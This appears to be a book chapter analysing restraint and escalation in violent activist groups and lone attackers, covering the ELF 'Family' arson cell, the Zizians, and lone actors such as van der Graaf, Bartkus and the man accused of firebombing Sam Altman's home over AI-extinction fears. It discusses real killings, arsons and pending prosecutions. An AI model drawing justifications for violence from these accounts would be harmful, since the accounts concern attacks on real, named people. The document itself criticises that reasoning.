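A run of attacks without a death says less about the attackers' care than it seems to. Suppose that each of the roughly 131 attacks that the Justice Department claimed in 1993 and 1994 had a 1% chance of killing someone, independently of the others. The chance that nobody would die is

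0.99^131 ≈ 0.27

or about 27%. People could therefore take a 1% risk with a stranger's life 131 times and still have a better than one in four chance of killing nobody. If the risk had been 3% per attack, the chance of no deaths would have been only about 2%, so the attacks were probably less dangerous than that.

The drug industry's association counted 135 visits in 2001 alone to the homes of people linked to Huntingdon, but only seven attacks that caused slight injuries. The activists knew where these people lived and went there repeatedly, often when their campaign was losing, so any of them who wanted to kill a director would have had many chances. A bomb can fail to kill by accident, but luck cannot explain more than a hundred visits without a serious attempt at murder. This suggests that the visitors did not want to kill, or did not dare to.

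## How closed groups lose those limits

British animal activists restrained one another partly because they had to face one another afterwards. Hunt saboteurs lived with the consequences of what their friends did, readers of *Arkangel* wrote in to complain about car bombs, and SHAC risked losing supporters. Members of a small group that hides from its own movement may have the same scruples, but they have fewer people to remind them of those scruples.

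Research on armed groups, religious sects and ordinary discussion groups suggests how closed groups lose their restraint. The steps overlap, and few groups go through all of them.

### How a group closes itself off

People often join closed groups through friends. The political scientist Donatella della Porta, who studied left-wing armed groups in Italy, found that most recruits already had friends or relatives inside. Once they had joined, they spent more time with one another and less with everyone else. In 1965, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark described a similar pattern in a peaceful group, after following some of the first American converts to the Unification Church. Those who converted fully had strong ties to members and weak ties, or none, to anyone else.

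Ties outside the group can restrain a member even if politics never comes up. A sister who knows nothing about the cause can still notice that her brother has become frightening. In Schuurman and Carthy's comparison of extremists, those who never attacked anyone were more likely to be raising children. This is consistent with family ties restraining people, although parents may also just have less time.

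Secrecy then narrows the range of advice. Someone who plans to burn a building can safely discuss it only with people who will not call the police, and most of them already approve. Suppose that 50 of a movement's 1,000 members favour arson. At an open meeting of the movement, their opponents would outnumber them 19 to 1. If six of the 50 meet in secret, everyone in the room agrees. Without anyone lying, all six come away with a badly misleading impression of what thoughtful people in the movement believe. In the Charlottesville experiments, conviction was associated with greater acceptance of violence only among people who thought that others shared their values, and a secret meeting can easily give people that impression.

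Members with doubts also tend to leave. Suppose ten people's willingness to use violence runs from 1 to 10, so that the average is 5.5. If the three least willing leave, the average rises to 7 without anyone having changed their mind. The people at 4 and 5, who were near the middle of the original group, are now the least willing, and if they leave too, the average rises to 8. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, called this "evaporative cooling" in a 2007 essay, because a liquid cools when its fastest molecules escape. The economist Albert Hirschman had argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people quickest to leave a failing organisation are often those who would have complained the most.

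Those who remain may have trouble leaving because of *bridge-burning*, which means doing something that makes it hard or impossible to return to an earlier life. Quitting a job or breaking with one's parents can do this, but a serious crime has a stronger effect. Every accomplice can now send the others to prison, so the group sees anyone who leaves as a threat. The law can add to the problem. Under the federal law that prosecutors used against American arsonists in the 2000s, a first conviction for using a firebomb in a violent crime carried at least 30 years and a second carried life, so someone who had set two fires and expected to be caught had little more to lose.

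People also come to value what they have suffered for. In 1959 the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made some women read embarrassing words aloud before they could join a discussion group. These women rated a deliberately boring discussion as more interesting than women who had joined easily did. Risking prison is very different from being embarrassed in a laboratory, but people who have risked prison probably find it at least as hard to admit that they were wasting their time.

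Committing a crime such as arson makes it risky to confess, but not necessarily to stop. An arsonist whom the police have not identified can stop setting fires and carry on with ordinary life, but a fugitive cannot, because taking an ordinary job, signing a lease or visiting a doctor may lead to arrest.

### What discussion does to people who already agree

*Group polarisation* is the tendency of people who discuss a question to move further in the direction they already leaned. James Stoner, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came across it in 1961. He asked people to advise imaginary characters, such as an engineer choosing between a secure job and a risky one, and then had them discuss the cases in groups. The groups usually recommended more risk than their members had recommended, on average, when alone. Other researchers soon found that groups that started out cautious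 became more cautious. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that political attitudes shift too. French students who liked de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and their dislike of Americans also grew with discussion.

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran a more realistic version in Colorado in 2005. They had people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, discuss climate policy, affirmative action and civil unions in groups of about six from the same city. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups became more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and opinions within each group became more alike. The final ratings were anonymous, so participants were probably not just agreeing out of politeness.

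One explanation is that people hear new arguments, most of which favour the side the group already prefers. Suppose six people each know two arguments for burning a laboratory and one against. The arguments for it are all different, but all six have the same objection, that someone might get hurt. After they meet and share their arguments, they all know twelve for and one against. Each has responded sensibly to a skewed sample of arguments.

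The other main explanation is social comparison. People like to be at least as committed as those around them to whatever the group values, so when they discover that others are more committed, they become more committed themselves. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found support for both explanations, with stronger effects for the exchange of arguments.

These experiments mostly involved strangers who talked for less than an hour, and the shifts were modest. No laboratory experiment has shown that discussion leads peaceful people to kill. The theory also does not predict that a closed group will always become more violent. If most members lean towards arson and against killing, discussion should make them keener on arson and more opposed to killing. The limits a group keeps may therefore depend on the limits its members held when they joined.

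### The Earth Liberation Front cell known as "the Family"

Between 1996 and 2001, a changing group of around 20 people in the western United States set fire to ranger stations, timber company offices, meat plants, a ski resort and a university building. They also toppled an electricity pylon. Members claimed their attacks for the Earth Liberation Front (ELF), the Animal Liberation Front or both. Prosecutors, who called the group "the Family", put the damage at more than $40 million. Most of what is publicly known about life inside the group comes from court cases and from interviews with former members, notably in Marshall Curry and Sam Cullman's documentary *If a Tree Falls* (2011). Both kinds of evidence are biased, because defendants who wanted shorter sentences had reason to say what prosecutors wanted to hear, and people who speak to film-makers usually want sympathy.

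#### How members were drawn in

Many of them met through campaigns to save old forests, especially around Eugene, Oregon. Chelsea Gerlach was a teenager when she met William Rodgers at a protest against logging in Idaho. Rodgers was an older activist who became one of the cell's leaders. Stanislas Meyerhoff had been Gerlach's boyfriend in high school. Daniel McGowan, the son of a New York police officer, joined environmental campaigns in the city before he moved west.

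McGowan and others had tried lawful protest and civil disobedience first. In June 1997, police in Eugene used large amounts of pepper spray on people who had climbed trees to stop the city from cutting them down for a car park. The trees came down the same day. Activists who were there said this was when they lost faith in peaceful protest.

A month later, members of the cell burned down Cavel West, a horse slaughterhouse in Redmond, Oregon. Local people had complained about the plant for years without success, and it never reopened. People already inclined to arson could take this as strong evidence that it worked where letters and petitions had failed, but the outcome was not typical. In October 1998 Rodgers, with Gerlach's help, burned buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado to stop the resort from expanding into lynx habitat. The resort rebuilt, and the expansion went ahead.

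#### How they justified arson

The ELF's guidelines were to inflict economic damage on those who profit from destroying nature, educate the public, and take all necessary precautions against harming any animal, human or not. Members could therefore think of arson as non-violent, as many British activists did. At her sentencing, Gerlach said she had acted out of despair and anger about the state of the environment. She added that she had realised years earlier that arson was neither an effective nor an appropriate way to change things.

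The group's secrecy made its members worse at checking facts. On 21 May 2001 they burned the office of a horticulture research centre at the University of Washington, along with buildings and vehicles at a poplar farm in Oregon. They believed both places were involved in genetically engineering trees. The farm was growing conventional hybrids, and many people outside the cell could have told them so. McGowan, who took part in the Oregon fire, later said the mistake troubled him.

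#### Whether they argued about attacking people

From about 2000, members held secret meetings that they called the "Book Club", where they shared skills and discussed strategy. Prosecutors and some former members have said that people at the later meetings raised the possibility of attacking individuals as well as property. Others objected strongly. Accounts differ on how serious the talk was, and no member is known to have tried to attack anyone.

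The group's fires became more ambitious, but its members quarrelled over a proposal to attack people and did not adopt it. Group polarisation would predict roughly this of people who had leaned towards arson and against killing from the start.

#### Intention and luck

No one died in the fires, but that alone is weak evidence of care. If each of 20 fires had carried a 14% chance of killing someone, independently of the others, there would still have been about a one in 20 chance of no deaths (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The longer record of the two movements is more informative. None of the 239 attacks that Chermak and colleagues counted killed anyone. To have even a one in 20 chance of that, the average risk per attack could not have been much above 1.2%:

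0.9875^239 ≈ 0.05

The members of the Family generally struck at night, when they expected the buildings to be empty, so their attacks were probably much less deadly than random arson of occupied buildings would have been. At Vail, by later accounts, Rodgers came across hunters sheltering in one building and left it alone, though he burned others on the same mountain. He evidently did not want to kill them, but he was willing to light fires in the dark near people he had not expected to find there. Firefighters then had to fight the fires, and no precaution by an arsonist can guarantee that a roof will not fall on them.

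#### Why the cell broke up

The last fire for which prosecutors charged members of the Family was in October 2001, at a government wild-horse facility in California. After that the group drifted apart without a police raid. By the end of the year its members had quarrelled about tactics, some doubted that the fires were doing any good, and the September 11 attacks had made the public and the police far less tolerant of anything resembling terrorism.

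Investigators got their breakthrough when Jacob Ferguson, who had taken part in many of the fires, agreed to visit his old friends and secretly record them. Agents began making arrests in December 2005. Rodgers killed himself in jail that month. Members had sworn never to inform on one another, but several agreed to cooperate when they faced possible life sentences. In 2007 Judge Ann Aiken sentenced ten members to about 3 to 13 years in prison.

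### A name that anyone can use

The Family was unusually organised for the ELF, which had no membership list or headquarters. Louis Beam, an American white supremacist, popularised this kind of leaderless resistance. He promoted it in the 1980s and 1990s because an informer who infiltrates one cell cannot betray the rest.

The sociologist Paul Joosse pointed out another advantage in *Leaderless Resistance and Ideological Inclusion* (2007). Radical environmentalists disagree about issues such as anarchism, animal rights, immigration and whether humans matter more than other species. These disagreements would have split a normal organisation. The ELF asked people only to act against the destruction of nature, so they could act in the group's name whatever else they believed.

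The same arrangement frees individuals from the movement's ethical rules. The ELF's guideline against harming people was clear enough, but each cell decided for itself which precautions were necessary, and nobody could expel a cell that got it wrong. In August 2002, somebody burned a US Forest Service research station in Pennsylvania. Whoever claimed the fire for the ELF dismissed non-violence as a flawed ideology and warned that the movement would "no longer hesitate to pick up the gun". The ELF had no committee that could approve or withdraw this change of policy.

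Yet nobody in the ELF is known to have shot anyone afterwards. Perhaps most people chose that name because they liked what it stood for, including the guidelines. A shared name can attract people who already accept its limits, even if no one enforces them, but it offers much less protection against the rare person who doesn't accept them.

### The Zizians

The group that outsiders call the Zizians had no such tradition to borrow from. Its name comes from Ziz LaSota, a computer scientist and blogger whom the authorities describe as its leader. In court filings reported by the San Mateo Daily Journal, LaSota's lawyers said she avoids the word "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. As of December 2026, several prosecutions were under way and no court had convicted anyone of any of the killings.

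#### What they believed

LaSota and most of her friends came from the rationalist community, a network centred on the San Francisco Bay Area whose members try to reason more accurately. Many rationalists worry that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. LaSota shared this fear but thought the people working on the problem were ignoring animals. An AI that served only human interests might keep the slaughterhouses open for ever. She and her friends were vegans who regarded eating meat as a terrible crime, so in their view almost everyone they met was guilty of it.

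LaSota also believed that the two halves of a person's brain could have different genders and values, and that either half could be good or evil. This belief let her explain disagreement as a defect in the other person. She and others tried to separate the halves by going without sleep, which can impair judgement.

The most unusual part of the group's thinking came from *timeless decision theory*, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010. Under most theories of rational choice, people should pick the act that will cause the best results. Yudkowsky proposed that people should instead choose as if they were setting the result of their decision process, both in their own choice and in any prediction someone else has already made of it.

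Blackmail shows the difference. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 and will otherwise do $20,000 worth of damage. Once the threat has arrived, paying is cheaper. But a blackmailer who can predict people's behaviour will not bother to threaten someone who never pays. If he threatens everyone who would pay, but only a fraction *q* of those who would refuse, and always carries out his threats, then the expected costs are

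paying: $1,000

refusing: *q* × $20,000

Refusing leads to a smaller loss as long as *q* is below 5%. Someone who is reliably and visibly stubborn may do better than someone who gives in.

According to journalists and former associates, LaSota turned this into a demand never to yield to a threat, whatever the consequences, and to fight back as hard as possible. That does not follow from the theory. The case for refusing depends on opponents predicting the refusal and holding back because of it. A landlord who sues every tenant who stops paying rent won't be deterred this way, so *q* is close to 1, and refusing costs nearly $20,000 while paying costs $1,000. The theory also provides no way to distinguish blackmail from a legitimate bill, and someone who treats every unwelcome demand as blackmail will get into many fights.

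#### How the group became isolated

In 2017 LaSota began recruiting people to live cheaply on boats, including an old tugboat that the group sailed down from Alaska and later abandoned. Relations with other rationalists were already poor. The Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, had stopped inviting LaSota to its events after staff became worried about her ideas and behaviour. She and her friends, many of them transgender women, accused the center of discriminating against transgender women and misusing donations.

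In November 2019 LaSota and three others, some in robes and masks, protested at one of the centre's retreats in northern California. Police wrongly believed they were armed and responded in force. The four later sued, alleging excessive force and mistreatment in custody, but the court dismissed the case. An anonymous rationalist then published a warning that called the group a cult and gave it its name.

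The warning may have protected potential recruits, but it also completed a break that both sides had wanted. After that, hardly anyone LaSota respected could argue with her. Paul Hill's church had expelled him for similarly good reasons and with the same drawback.

In August 2022 LaSota faked her death in a boating accident. One of the four protesters has said that they broke off contact with the group that year, before the first violence. Others were becoming more involved. Ophelia Bauckholt, a German mathematician who worked as a trader in New York, stopped answering her friends in the autumn of 2023, and Teresa Youngblut did the same in May 2024.

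#### Six deaths

Some members of the group had been living in vehicles on land in Vallejo, California, that belonged to an elderly man, Curtis Lind. They stopped paying rent, and Lind went to court to evict them. In November 2022, by his own account, several of them attacked him with knives and a sword. He lost an eye. He shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian.

On New Year's Eve, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko at their home in Pennsylvania. Their daughter Michelle, a friend of LaSota's, had been estranged from them. Prosecutors say her mother had texted her an apology for the rift a few hours before the shooting.

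In January 2025, two fatal attacks took place within four days. On the 17th, someone stabbed Lind to death outside his property. He was 82 and was due to testify about the earlier attack. On the 20th, Border Patrol agents stopped Youngblut and Bauckholt on a motorway in Vermont. The shooting that followed killed Bauckholt and an agent, David Maland.

Two of the six people whose deaths are linked to the group were its own members. Lind shot Borhanian, and a Border Patrol agent shot Bauckholt. Prosecutors accuse people connected with the group of murdering the other four. They have also charged two of Lind's alleged attackers with murdering Borhanian, because California law can hold people responsible for a death that their crime provokes.

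| Defendant | Main accusations | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Attempted murder of Lind in 2022; murder of Borhanian | Trial due in January 2027; Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind in 2025 | Has pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty; no verdict reported |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents; lying to buy guns; gun and drug offences in Maryland | Denies killing her parents; charged with their murder in June 2026 |
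| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland | Has pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty; no trial date in June, hearing on evidence in September |
| Ziz LaSota | Having guns as a fugitive; gun and drug offences in Maryland; obstructing the Zajko investigation | No charge over any death; has pleaded not guilty to the federal gun charge and will represent herself |
| Daniel Blank | Gun, drug and trespassing offences in Maryland | No charge over any death; case pending in June |

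All seven were in jail in early 2026, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, but Scolforo and Whittle (2026) soon reported in *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* that one member had got out on bail. Doubts about whether defendants are fit for trial have caused some of the delays. A California judge halted Dao's case for that reason, according to Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025), and a federal judge granted a request to have LaSota assessed. By November, LaSota was set to represent herself, according to Fenton (2026) in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

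Judging by what is public, some of the cases are stronger than others. In the Zajko case, District Attorney Tanner Rouse told reporters that "we don't have a smoking gun" (VTDigger, 2026). He said he was certain that Michelle Zajko had been in the house and had arranged the deaths, but he did not claim to know who fired or who else was there. Law&Crime also reports an allegation that she drew up a list of mistakes made during the killings. Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father may have shot her mother and then himself. In a letter quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), she wrote that she and her friends "aren't a murder cult".

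In the Vermont case, prosecutors say that Youngblut got out of the car and fired at the agents without warning, and that Bauckholt tried to draw a gun. The agents had said they made the stop because a visa appeared to have expired. Youngblut's lawyers reply that the agents already knew the visa was valid and had decided, more than half an hour into the stop, to remove the pair by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling". NHPR's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) describes the lawyers' request for a court order to preserve the evidence. If the defence is right about the visa, the agents' account is less credible, but that alone would not show who fired first or why.

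#### Whether their beliefs explain the killings

None of the people killed ran a slaughterhouse or an AI company, and prosecutors have suggested more ordinary motives. They say that Snyder killed Lind to stop him from testifying (Open Vallejo, 2025), and the 2022 attack followed a dispute over rent. Rouse said it was hard to say why anyone had killed the Zajkos. If the allegations are true, most of this violence would not count as harmful direct action, because it did not help animals or make AI safer.

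The group's beliefs could still have contributed indirectly. People who think that yielding to a threat is always a mistake may resist an eviction violently. People who think that nearly everyone takes part in mass murder by eating meat may also be less reluctant to hurt an outsider, much as the theory of moral disengagement would predict. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has proved that either led to any of the killings, and the defendants have mostly denied the acts instead of defending them. Hill and Kaczynski both explained at length why they had killed, but no one has done so in these cases.

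LaSota's influence is just as uncertain. Fenton calls her exact role unclear, and her writings cannot show that she told anyone to kill.

If prosecutors are right, each crime created a reason for the next, and this explains the sequence better than decision theory does. The members who stopped paying rent faced eviction, the alleged attack on Lind led to murder charges against two of them, and a guilty verdict depended partly on a witness whom another associate then allegedly killed. People with no interest in philosophy have escalated in the same way.

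### Why one group may have spared people

Members of both groups were mostly young, believed they had seen a catastrophe that others were ignoring, and had given up on the larger movement they came from. Both groups kept secrets and trusted few outsiders. These traits cannot explain why the Family killed nobody, because the Zizians shared them.

Members of the Family inherited a rule against harming people, and a name that would have made no sense if they broke it. LaSota's friends apparently had no equivalent rule, and the principle they drew from decision theory told them to escalate whenever someone pushed them. The Family also chose when and where to act, so an arsonist who arrived at an office at three in the morning could walk away if a light suggested someone was inside. The killings linked to the Zizians mostly involved people in personal conflict with members, or police who had stopped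 them. In such encounters, someone carrying a gun may have only seconds to decide whether to shoot.

Living together may also weaken a group's limits. The Zizians shared boats, vans and rented rooms, sometimes for years, while most members of the Family had homes and jobs and met to plan or carry out attacks. But living together doesn't always make a group more violent. Members of the Weather Underground, an American group that opposed the Vietnam War, lived together in hiding. In March 1970, three of them died in New York when a bomb they were building went off. They had meant to use it at a dance for soldiers and their partners. The group's surviving leaders condemned the plan, and from then on the group mostly bombed empty buildings after telephoning a warning. This suggests that a closed group can restore a limit it has lost, at least if its leaders want to and the group is directly affected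 by a disaster.

With so few cases, any of these differences could be a coincidence. The one that seems most likely to matter is how easily members could stop. For some time after the last fire, the police did not know who most of the Family were, and its members could go back to ordinary life. When agents arrested McGowan in December 2005, he was working in New York for an organisation that gave legal information to abused women. LaSota, Zajko and Blank were living in box trucks at the end of a dirt road in Maryland when police arrested them in February 2025, and LaSota was already wanted in more than one state.

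## People who attack alone

When members of the Family talked about attacking people, others in the room objected. A *lone actor*, a person who plans and carries out an attack without the direction of a group, has no comrades to restrain them or urge them on.

Most people who attack alone have ties to other radicals, in person or online. In *End of the Lone Wolf* (2019), Schuurman and five colleagues urged researchers to drop the term "lone wolf" because these ties usually helped attackers form their motives and sometimes helped them get the means to attack. Even Kaczynski borrowed ideas from published critics of technology.

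### What the datasets show

For *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert collected press reports and court records on 119 people in the United States and Europe who carried out or planned attacks alone or, in a few cases, with one partner.

| Among the 119 lone actors | Share |
|---|---|
| Other people knew about their grievance | 82% |
| They told family or friends that they intended to act | 64% |
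| They wrote letters or public statements about their beliefs beforehand | 59% |
| Others described them as socially isolated | 53% |
| They had a criminal conviction | 41% |
| They were unemployed | 40% |
| They lived alone | 37% |
| They had a history of mental illness | 32% |

Almost two-thirds of lone attackers told someone close to them what they meant to do. Their plans are therefore often less secret than a closed cell's, and the person they tell can try to talk them out of it or call the police. But nobody knows how many people say such things and never attack. If there are thousands of them for every attacker, such remarks are a poor warning sign.

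The figure for isolation is less reliable than it seems because it often comes from what neighbours told reporters after an attack. Also, nearly half of the attackers were never described as isolated.

About 18% of the 119 lone actors, or roughly 21 people, acted for a single issue such as abortion or animal rights. They were more likely than the others to be married, to have criminal convictions and a history of mental illness, and to give a specific warning before the attack. They were less likely to appear isolated. Hill, a married father who had gone on television to defend killing, fits part of that description. Because the group is so small, a handful of different cases could change these results.

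Many lone actors also had a personal crisis shortly before they attacked. *The role of grievance in fatal family violence* describes early research that found such crises in lone-actor terrorists and in people who committed mass killings at schools and workplaces. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence* cites evidence that these kinds of attacker develop through similar social and psychological processes. In a US Secret Service study of 41 school attackers, 98% had suffered something they saw as a major loss. Many other teenagers may have too, so the figure alone doesn't show that loss distinguishes attackers from their peers.

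### How much mental illness explains

In *A False Dichotomy?* (2015), Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared the same number of lone actors, 119, with 119 members of terrorist groups. They found a history of mental illness in 38 of the lone actors and four of the group members. The ratio of the odds is

(38 / 81) / (4 / 115) ≈ 13.5

The likelihood is 9.5 times as high (38 versus four), not 13.5 times as people often repeat, because 13.5 is a ratio of odds. One likely reason for this still very large gap is that groups turn away recruits who seem unstable, since an unreliable member can get everyone arrested.

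Another reason may be that nobody examined the group members closely. *Psychopathology of Young Terrorist Offenders, and the Interaction With Ideology and Grievances* reports that clinicians found a disorder or relevant symptoms in 69% of the adults who had committed their crimes with others and had a psychiatrist's or psychologist's report available to the court. Courts may mostly order reports on people who seem unwell, which would inflate that figure. But 63% of all adult offenders had a report, and 73% of those reports described a disorder or symptoms. So even if every adult without a report was healthy, the overall share would be about 46% (0.63 × 0.73). The definition is broad, since it includes traits and symptoms that fall short of a diagnosis, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the 3.4% that Corner and Gill found in groups.

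Terrorists as a whole do not appear to have a higher rate of mental illness than the general population. Sarma, Carthy and Cox combined studies of 73 samples in *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* (2022). In the 18 samples with data on lifetime diagnoses of mental disorders, the pooled rate was 17.4%, compared with their estimate of 29% for the general population. They thought rates might be higher among lone actors, and they rated every study as having a high risk of bias.

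Lone actors seem to differ from the public in some ways. Clemmow and colleagues found that they were more likely than ordinary survey respondents to have a diagnosed mental disorder, low self-control and a history of substance abuse. Severe illness may matter more than mental illness in general. *Radicalisation in adolescents* cites a study that found schizophrenia in 8% of lone-actor terrorists, a higher rate than in group members or the public, though hardly anyone with schizophrenia becomes a terrorist.

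A diagnosis of mental illness does not show that the attacker's moral reasons were fake. Corner and Gill found that lone actors with a mental illness could plan about as carefully as those without one. An illness can make a bad argument more convincing, or weaken the fear that would have kept someone from acting on it.

### Two kinds of lone actor

The psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko think lone actors come in at least two kinds. In *Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists* (2014), they began with assassins and school attackers, who also mostly act alone. Both groups shared a grievance, depression, a recent personal crisis and experience with weapons. From this they drew a "disconnected-disordered" profile of someone with a grievance, weapons experience, few social ties and a psychological disorder.

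The other profile, "caring-compelled", describes someone who feels strangers' suffering so strongly that they cannot bear to do nothing. Vera Zasulich is the classic example. In 1878 she shot and wounded the governor of St Petersburg because he had ordered the flogging of a prisoner she had never met. A jury acquitted her. Clayton Waagner, who later sent fake anthrax to abortion clinics, said he was grieving for his stillborn granddaughter when God asked him how he could mourn one child and do nothing about millions.

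Company and treatment might keep a disconnected man with a gun from attacking. A woman who already has an ordinary social life but cannot stop thinking about a flogged prisoner would probably need a nonviolent way to help him.

But the caring-compelled profile is based on a few life stories, some of them told by the attackers, who have reason to say they acted out of compassion. Waagner also had a long criminal record before his granddaughter died, so compassion can't fully explain why he was willing to break the law.

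### The wish to matter

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski offers a single explanation for both kinds. His *significance quest theory* holds that people want to matter, and that extremism can be a way to satisfy that want. The theory has three parts. The first is a *need* to matter, which grows when someone suffers or fears humiliation or failure, or sees a chance to become a hero. The second is a *narrative* in which violence for a cause earns significance. The third is a *network* of people who believe the narrative, vouch for it and honour those who act on it.

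Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski (2017) studied 1,496 people in the United States who had committed ideological crimes. Those who had failed at work or had trouble in their relationships were more likely to have used violence. So were those with radical friends, though radical relatives made no clear difference. The study included non-violent offenders for comparison, but it relied on public records, which may exaggerate the link with personal troubles because journalists look harder for them when an offender was violent.

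David Webber and colleagues (2018) found that detained militants in Sri Lanka and the Philippines who reported more humiliation also held more extreme views. In their experiments, Americans who felt a loss of significance wanted more certainty, which was associated with more extreme political opinions.

The theory's main weakness is that it can fit almost any life, because a man's actions can be explained as an attempt to restore his significance if he has failed or to gain more if he has succeeded. The theory also assumes that a close network rewards the attacker, which lone actors lack unless an imagined audience counts as one.

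### Volkert van der Graaf

On 6 May 2002, nine days before a Dutch general election, Volkert van der Graaf shot and killed Pim Fortuyn, a politician who had called Islam a backward culture and wanted to close the country to most asylum seekers. Van der Graaf was 32 and had a partner and a baby daughter. He worked for an environmental group he had helped to found, which challenged factory farms' permits in court and often won.

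After he confessed, van der Graaf said he had killed Fortuyn because Fortuyn was, in his view, a growing danger to vulnerable groups, such as Muslims and asylum seekers. He said Fortuyn was using these groups to gain power, and he compared Fortuyn's rise to that of the Nazis in the 1930s. Many people assumed instead that van der Graaf had killed for the sake of animals, since Fortuyn had scoffed at environmentalists and defended fur farming. Van der Graaf said he told nobody about his plan.

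Experts at the Pieter Baan Centre, a state clinic that assesses defendants, observed him for several weeks. They diagnosed obsessive-compulsive personality disorder, which is marked by perfectionism and inflexibility and is distinct from obsessive-compulsive disorder. In his case it included rigid moral judgement. They still considered him fully responsible for his actions. Prosecutors wanted a life term, but in 2003 the court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He left prison in 2014.

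A rigid conscience might help explain why he did not leave Fortuyn for others to deal with, but it can't explain much more. Low estimates put the share of adults with this disorder at about 2%, which would have been roughly 240,000 people in the Netherlands, and only one of them shot Fortuyn. The clinicians also knew what he had done when they assessed him. They might have considered someone principled who campaigned just as stubbornly but never shot anyone.

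Van der Graaf's prediction about Dutch democracy was wrong, and ten years of learning to win court cases against farmers had not qualified him to make it. Fortuyn was not Hitler, and killing him did not stop his party, which came second in the election and entered the government. That government collapsed within three months, largely because of the party's own quarrels.

He fits Kruglanski's theory only loosely, because he had suffered no obvious humiliation and had work that mattered to him. The "caring-compelled" profile describes him better, though his diagnosis and secrecy are more typical of the other profile.

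### Guy Bartkus

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. No patients were inside, and the clinic's stored eggs and embryos survived.

In recordings and writings, Bartkus called himself anti-life and complained that he had been born without his consent. The view that it is wrong to create new people is called *antinatalism*. Its best-known defender, the philosopher David Benatar, argued for it in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). If a person exists, Benatar says, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. If they never exist, the absence of their pain is good, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody is missing it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, so being born is always a harm.

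Critics usually object that Benatar treats pain and pleasure differently without good reason. If the absence of pain can be good when there is nobody to enjoy it, the absence of pleasure could be bad when there is nobody to miss it. Benatar replies that his asymmetry explains the common judgement that people have a duty not to create a child who would be miserable, but no duty to create one who would be happy.

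None of this implies that anyone should die. Benatar holds that a life not worth starting can still be worth continuing, and that death is usually a further harm. Bartkus was closer to *efilism* (from "life" spelled backwards), an online offshoot that wants all sentient life to end, and to *promortalism*, the view that it is better to die sooner. But the moderators of a large efilist forum condemned the bombing.

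His argument about consent counts against the bombing. If it is wrong to impose the harms of life on someone who never agreed to them, it is also wrong to wound a passer-by with shrapnel. He could have replied that only total suffering matters, so injuring four people is acceptable if it prevents enough births. But then the bombing had to prevent births. Most would-be parents do not need a clinic, and those who do can go to another one, just as Britton's patients could go to another doctor.

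Antinatalism therefore explains the choice of target but little else. A close friend of his had died violently a few weeks earlier, and he connected her death with his decision. He also wanted to die. He might have harmed only himself if he had not been an antinatalist, and his grief may be why he went beyond arguing online. He also did not act entirely alone, according to prosecutors, who charged Daniel Park, a man who shared his views, with supplying materials for the bomb. Park died in custody before a trial.

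### Daniel Moreno-Gama

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, of trying to kill Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, 2026) alleges that he travelled from Texas and threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home on 10 April 2026. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police say they found him with a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quotes the phrase "our impending extinction" from his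 writing.

The fire burned part of a driveway gate and hurt nobody, and his lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, according to the SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). To convict him on those counts, prosecutors must prove that he meant to kill. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson on 5 May, according to Newsday (2026), and in July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Ward said the defendant had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead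 of prosecution, but the defence was not yet asking for that.

It is not certain he acted alone. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call may or may not have been connected to the attack.

#### What he said in January

The best evidence of his thinking comes from journalists rather than prosecutors. Longview Investigations interviewed him in late January, after he told one of its journalists in a private message that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". He was referring to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive in a case that mixes personal grievance with principle.

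Moreno-Gama said he had come to AI through the arguments of Yudkowsky and others, and had noticed that their opponents often lacked good replies. When asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person would not make much difference. He said he did not agree with what Mangione did, but found it interesting that many people had excused it.

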